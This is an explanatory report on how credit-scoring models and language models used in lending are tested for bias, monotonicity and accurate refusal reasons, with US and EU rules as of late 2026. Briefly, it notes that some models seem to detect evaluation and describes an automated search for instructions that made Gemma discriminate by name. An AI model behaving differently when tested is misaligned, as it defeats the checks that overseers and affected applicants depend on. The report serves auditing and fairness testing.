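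Two experiments on earlier models varied race and credit score together. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Bowen and others, who built 6,000 applications from 1,000 real ones and found racial disparities in GPT-4 Turbo's decisions. The other, *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), used credit scores from 500 to 850. Below 600, the models generally offered Black applicants higher interest rates than white applicants but expressed more confidence in approving them, so a tester who looked at only one of these outputs would have misjudged the other. Above about 650, the difference in approval confidence disappeared.

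*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which eighteen current models rated an application for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100. The applicant's race, sex, age, citizenship and education varied, but the income, debts and credit score stayed the same. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. On average, Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white applicants, women 0.53 points higher than men, and people with a degree 1.54 points higher than people without one. The differences by race and sex were small and ran opposite to the usual concern that models disadvantage Black applicants and women. Some models departed from this pattern, including Claude Sonnet 5, which gave Black applicants lower ratings than white applicants. The average rating was about 77, so a one-point difference would change a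 decision only for applicants very close to the lender's cut-off.

Agarwal and colleagues found much larger differences when race was indicated indirectly, through the neighbourhood. They took real mortgage applications that lenders had denied and made 8,373 pairs that differed only in the neighbourhood. One version kept the original neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The other used a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then decided whether to approve each version.

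| Model | Average excess of denials for minority neighbourhoods, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the versions with a white neighbourhood. Tripathy and Buckmann had tested the same model by varying names and found no significant difference. The model therefore satisfied the rule that a name must not change the decision but violated the equivalent rule for a neighbourhood's racial make-up.

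Part of the neighbourhood effect may come from the experiment's design. The applications contained no credit score, savings or employment history, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a full file. Agarwal and colleagues also allowed small differences in neighbourhood income and used a text format that most of the models had not been trained on. They did not test larger models, which lenders are more likely to use.

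A model's reasons for denying applications can differ between neighbourhoods even when its denial rates barely do. Mistral denied both versions at nearly the same rate, but when it denied both, it gave more reasons for the minority neighbourhood. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons, compared with 2.56 for the other version. The finance model cited credit history more often in some minority neighbourhoods, although the applications included no information about it. A tester can also write rules for the reasons, such as requiring the model to cite only facts in the application.

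Telling a model to be fair did not reliably help. An instruction to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama 3.1's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but slightly increased Qwen's. Telling Llama 3.1 to act as a fair-lending examiner increased its gap to 14.1 points.

Instructions can also create a gap where there was none. Tripathy and Buckmann used a second language model to search for instructions that would make Gemma treat the two groups of names differently. One instruction found this way was to favour applicants whose names and regions matched the most successful past borrowers. It didn't mention race, but in 500 new pairs Gemma approved 37.6% of applicants with white names and 10.0% of those with Black names. A test result therefore applies to a model together with its instructions, and a lender that rewrites the instructions has to run the tests again. Some models also show signs of detecting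 when they are being evaluated, which makes their behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how they will treat real applicants.

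## How lenders and supervisors use such checks

Many lenders do not have to search for violations because they use credit scorecards, models whose effects can all be listed in a table. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) describes scorecards as still widely deployed, particularly in consumer lending.

### How scorecards control direction

A scorecard divides each feature into bands, gives points for each band and adds up the points. To set the points, the developer first compares the repaid and defaulted loans in each band:

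weight of evidence = ln(share of all repaid loans in the band ÷ share of all defaults in the band).

Suppose 3,000 past borrowers fall equally into three income bands, with 80 defaults in the lowest band, 50 in the middle and 20 in the highest. The bands' weights of evidence are −0.50, 0 and 0.95. A logistic regression for the chance of repayment multiplies these weights by a coefficient. A higher income can never lower the score if the weights rise from band to band and the coefficient is not negative, so the developer has to check both conditions.

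If the middle band has more defaults than the lowest, the developer can merge the two. This makes the scorecard monotone but hides a dip that may have been real. A negative coefficient, often the result of two features moving together, is more serious because it reverses the points for every applicant. In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues (2021), who work for the credit bureau Equifax, describe comparing each coefficient's sign with the pattern in the raw data as a standard exercise.

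Experts also look at the bands themselves. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) built a scorecard with 16 variables to represent industry practice. Default rates varied non-linearly with one of them, the number of months since the borrower's latest missed payment. Such patterns are a challenge to explain to stakeholders and regulators, according to the paper. Default rates by band give experts some evidence about whether their rule is right, though borrowers in different bands also differ in other ways.

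Researchers describe monotonicity as nearly compulsory in the industry. Tan writes that validation teams would reject a scorecard in which higher credit utilization lowered the estimated risk, however well it fitted the data. According to *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?*, lenders will not accept even the most accurate machine-learned model if it violates monotonicity. These claims describe what the industry expects, without figures on how many models lenders have rejected.

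### What Equifax and FICO say about their models

Equifax sells a method called NeuroDecision, which trains neural networks under monotonicity constraints. Equifax (2018) said in a press release that customers had been able to use it since March of that year, and that regulators and credit scoring experts had reviewed it. Equifax's *Explainable AI in practice* (2020) says the method eliminates "negative paths" through the network.

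A network with one hidden layer shows why this works. Write wᵢⱼ for the weight from feature i to hidden neuron j, vⱼ for the weight from that neuron to the output, and σ for the function that each neuron applies to its input. Ignoring any final step that preserves order, the output changes with feature i at the rate

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · vⱼ · σ′(input to neuron j).

The usual choices of σ never decrease as their input rises, so σ′ is never negative. If every product wᵢⱼ · vⱼ is zero or positive, raising the feature cannot lower any applicant's score. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the positive products could outweigh a small negative one for every applicant.

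Equifax also checks the finished network. For every consumer in the sample, McBurnett and colleagues calculate the slope of the score across each feature's entire range and require the slope to keep the same sign. Their method uses the network's formula, but a black-box tester could approximate the check by changing one feature of a real record in small steps.

FICO also builds the rule into training. Its *Trusted AI* says that an ordinary machine-learned model will be fully monotone only by "dumb luck". FICO limits each hidden neuron to one or two inputs, so that experts can inspect what it has learned, and constrains the direction of the output. It criticises developers who instead train many networks and search for a monotone one (close to what Ying suggested), because the search takes a lot of computing and may never find a suitable model.

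McBurnett and colleagues trained two pairs of research models, which Equifax never put into production, to show what happens without constraints. One pair predicted missed payments on car loans to people with poor credit, using 56 features and a sample of 200,000 consumers. The unconstrained network gave higher scores to people with larger amounts past due. The other pair used data on 45,000 customers of a European lender. The unconstrained XGBoost model had an AUC of 0.712, compared with 0.7105 for the constrained network, but it gave one customer extra points for having high loan payments relative to income.

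Equifax sells the constrained method, so it had an interest in this result, but Koklev's experiments also found that constraints often reduced accuracy only slightly. In slides about a project in Spain's regulatory sandbox, a programme for trying out financial products under supervision, Equifax makes the stronger claim that monotonicity makes a model "fully explainable" (*NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management*, 2024). But monotonicity fixes only the direction of each feature's effect, and the size of the effect can still depend on the applicant's other features in complicated ways.

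### When a reason for refusal misleads

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B and issues an official commentary on it. A lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

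Suppose a lender approves applicants who score 92 or more. An applicant who earns $40,000 scores 90, and the lender refuses the loan. The table compares this applicant with those who only just passed.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average points of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 18 | −6 |
| Debts | 25 | 26 | −1 |
| Missed payments | 33 | 30 | +3 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 18 | +2 |
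| Total | 90 | 92 | −2 |

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* accepts several ways of choosing the reasons for a credit denial. One is to pick the factors on which the applicant scores furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the passing score. By that method, the notice would list income first and debts second.

But this model breaks the income rule. It gives 12 points for an income of $40,000, 9 points for $45,000 and 20 points for $70,000. If the applicant reads the notice, finds a job that pays $45,000 and applies again, the score falls to 87.

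The lender may still have complied with the regulation. Under the commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and income was one of them. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice can say "income", which is accurate. "Income too low" is harder to judge, because an income of $70,000 would have led to approval, but a small raise would have hurt the application. The commentary does not address what happens when an applicant acts on a reason.

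The lender also can't solve the problem by leaving income out of the notice, because the commentary forbids omitting a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. Appendix C of Regulation B, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also forbids ticking the closest reason on a sample form if the lender did not use that factor. The lender has to correct the model, or at least find out which notices could mislead applicants.

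McBurnett and colleagues found a similar case in their unconstrained car-loan model. For one consumer, the main reason for a low score was a high outstanding balance on instalment loans, but paying the balance down would have lowered the score further.

A lender can test its notices with the same kind of query as other behavioural rules. For each reason, it changes the factor by several realistic amounts in the direction an applicant would try, and checks that the score never falls. With four reasons and five amounts each, this takes 20 queries per refusal. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes preventing the problem in training. It argues that the scores from all credit-decision models should move in the expected direction when a factor changes, because otherwise the reasons the models produce will not make sense.

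If a lender used a score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to disclose that score and up to four key factors behind it, or five if recent credit inquiries are one of them. The commentary says that these factors do not replace the lender's own reasons for refusal. The applicant may therefore receive two lists from two different models, only one of which the lender may be able to test.

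The duty to give reasons also affects which inputs are practical. *Machine Learning at the Credit Bureau*, a set of industry slides, asks whether a lender could give "It's December?" as its reason for refusing someone. The slides describe credit scores that use only the consumer's credit file and leave economic conditions to separate models. Tan's recession model, in which unemployment affects how much past debts count, could satisfy every monotonicity rule and still produce reasons that are hard to explain to an applicant.

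### The rules in force in December 2026

| Rules | Status | Monotonicity | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on model risk | Not binding | Not mentioned | Recommended in general terms |
| ECOA and Regulation B | Binding | Not required, apart from a rule about older applicants | Statistical validation required if the score uses age |
| EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | Adopted, but not yet applicable to credit scoring | Not required | Required in general terms |

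**US model risk guidance.** For 15 years, the main US text on managing models in banks was a letter known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and failing to follow it does not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. Tan writes that SR 11-7 made monotonicity a governance requirement, but it no longer applied when Tan's paper appeared in October, and the new guidance does not mention monotonicity.

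The new guidance does give banks reasons to run such checks. It calls testing a core part of model development and says that banks should also validate models they buy from vendors, even if the vendor withholds the code. When a model relies heavily on expert judgment, the guidance recommends assessing that judgment by comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes. A monotonicity constraint is an expert judgment, so this comparison can help assess whether the constraint is right, although sparse repayment records limit what it can show. The guidance excludes generative AI, so it does not cover a language model that assesses loan applications. It says only that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for such tools.

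Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), has one rule about whether a feature may raise or lower an applicant's score. A lender may use age in its score, but it may not treat applicants aged 62 or over less favourably than the younger age group that it favours most. A tester can check this by changing only the applicant's age. The regulation doesn't require income, debts or other ordinary features to affect the score in a particular direction, but checking their direction is still useful because lenders must give accurate reasons for adverse decisions.

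The CFPB has withdrawn some of its explanations of that duty, but this did not repeal the regulation. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular on refusal notices and complex algorithms, withdrawn on May 12, 2025. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) also lists a 2023 circular on the use of sample forms.

A larger change to Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three parts, none of which concerns refusal notices. One removes the "effects test", under which a seemingly neutral practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group. Lenders therefore have less reason under Regulation B to look for effects like the neighbourhood gaps that Agarwal and colleagues found in language models.

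The EU AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The Act's duties for high-risk credit systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. A private lender's system already in use by then will be subject to these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

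Once the duties apply, providers must test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, using measures and thresholds set in advance. A provider could set a maximum violation rate for the income rule as one of these thresholds, but the Act does not require this.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a score that a credit agency calculates and passes to a lender as high-risk. The high-risk category excludes models that assess only companies and models that banks use solely to calculate their capital requirements. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the category. The draft treats AI components that jointly influence a decision as one system, which supports testing them together.

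### What is known about models in use

Routine monitoring can miss violations. Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring Policy* (2024), a guide written mainly for small and medium-sized UK lenders such as credit unions, covers how well a model ranks borrowers, whether its average predictions match the outcomes, and whether the spread of its scores changes over time. It does not include tests of behavioural rules. The Freddie Mac results showed that a model can rank borrowers well and still often raise the PD when the credit score improves.

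Rule checks would also give lenders faster feedback because they don't require repayment outcomes. The guide says that lenders usually wait 12 to 18 months to see how new loans perform. It suggests using early missed payments as a substitute for defaults, but even these take about six months to appear.

None of these documents shows how often lenders test models in use against behavioural rules, or how many models fail. The Federal Reserve's guidance describes sound practice but does not report what examiners found in banks. *Trusted AI* gives no violation rates for FICO's products, and Equifax's comparison used research models. The companies' statements are good evidence that some developers build monotonicity into their models, but outsiders cannot use them to confirm that every deployed version obeys the rule.

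### Who can query a model

A lender's validation team has the best access when the lender built the model itself. The team can run invented applicants through the model, read the exact scores, examine the code and ask the developers to retrain it.

The same team may have much less access to a score it buys. Fair4All Finance explains that UK credit bureaus give lenders only each customer's score, not the model. The lender then has only a log of real people and their scores, which may contain few or no comparable pairs. The lender could ask the bureau to score invented records, or to run an agreed set of test pairs and share the results.

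An applicant can learn even less, and often sees only a decision and a few reasons. Submitting a second application with a false income would be dishonest and possibly illegal. The applicant could legitimately apply again after a real raise, but by then their debts, credit history and age may have changed too, and so may the model. Some lenders may offer a tool that shows how different answers affect the chance of approval. The Commission's draft treats such a tool as separate from credit scoring if it is not used in the assessment, so its results may not match those of the model that makes the decision.

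An outside auditor can query whatever the lender or a court provides. In the EU, an authority that protects fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act. If the documentation is not enough, it can ask that body to organise tests of the system.

Whoever provides the access, the auditor has to confirm that the model being tested is the one that decides real applications, because a substitute can behave very differently. McBurnett and colleagues built a logistic regression with the same 30 features as one of their neural networks, to see whether it could explain the network's scores. Consumers who scored 400 on the network scored from 348 to 563 on the regression. The main reasons for the score, or their order, differed for 95% of consumers. One feature also moved the score in the wrong direction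 in the regression but not in the network, so an auditor who tested the regression would have reported violations that were absent from the network.

The auditor can check that a model is the one the lender used by rescoring a random sample of past applications from the lender's records and comparing the results with the scores recorded at the time. If all the scores match in a sample of 300, the 95% upper bound on the share of past applications whose scores would differ is 3/300, or 1%. The lender must supply the original inputs and the version of the model in use on each date.

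The auditor can also compare the tested model's file with the one on the lender's live system. Two models with matching past scores may still disagree on invented applicants, and most test pairs include one. To compare the files, the auditor calculates a cryptographic hash of each, a short code that in practice two different files will not share. If the hashes match, the auditor has the right file. The auditor still has to check that both systems calculate the features in the same way, and repeat the comparison whenever the lender updates the model.

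Even the right model may make only part of the decision. Some lenders automatically refuse applicants who have had a bankruptcy, or send borderline cases to a loan officer. If a lender refuses everyone whose income is more than twice last year's, perhaps because it suspects fraud, an applicant could lose a loan by earning more, even though the model's score never falls as income rises. To detect this, the auditor has to send test pairs through the entire decision process.
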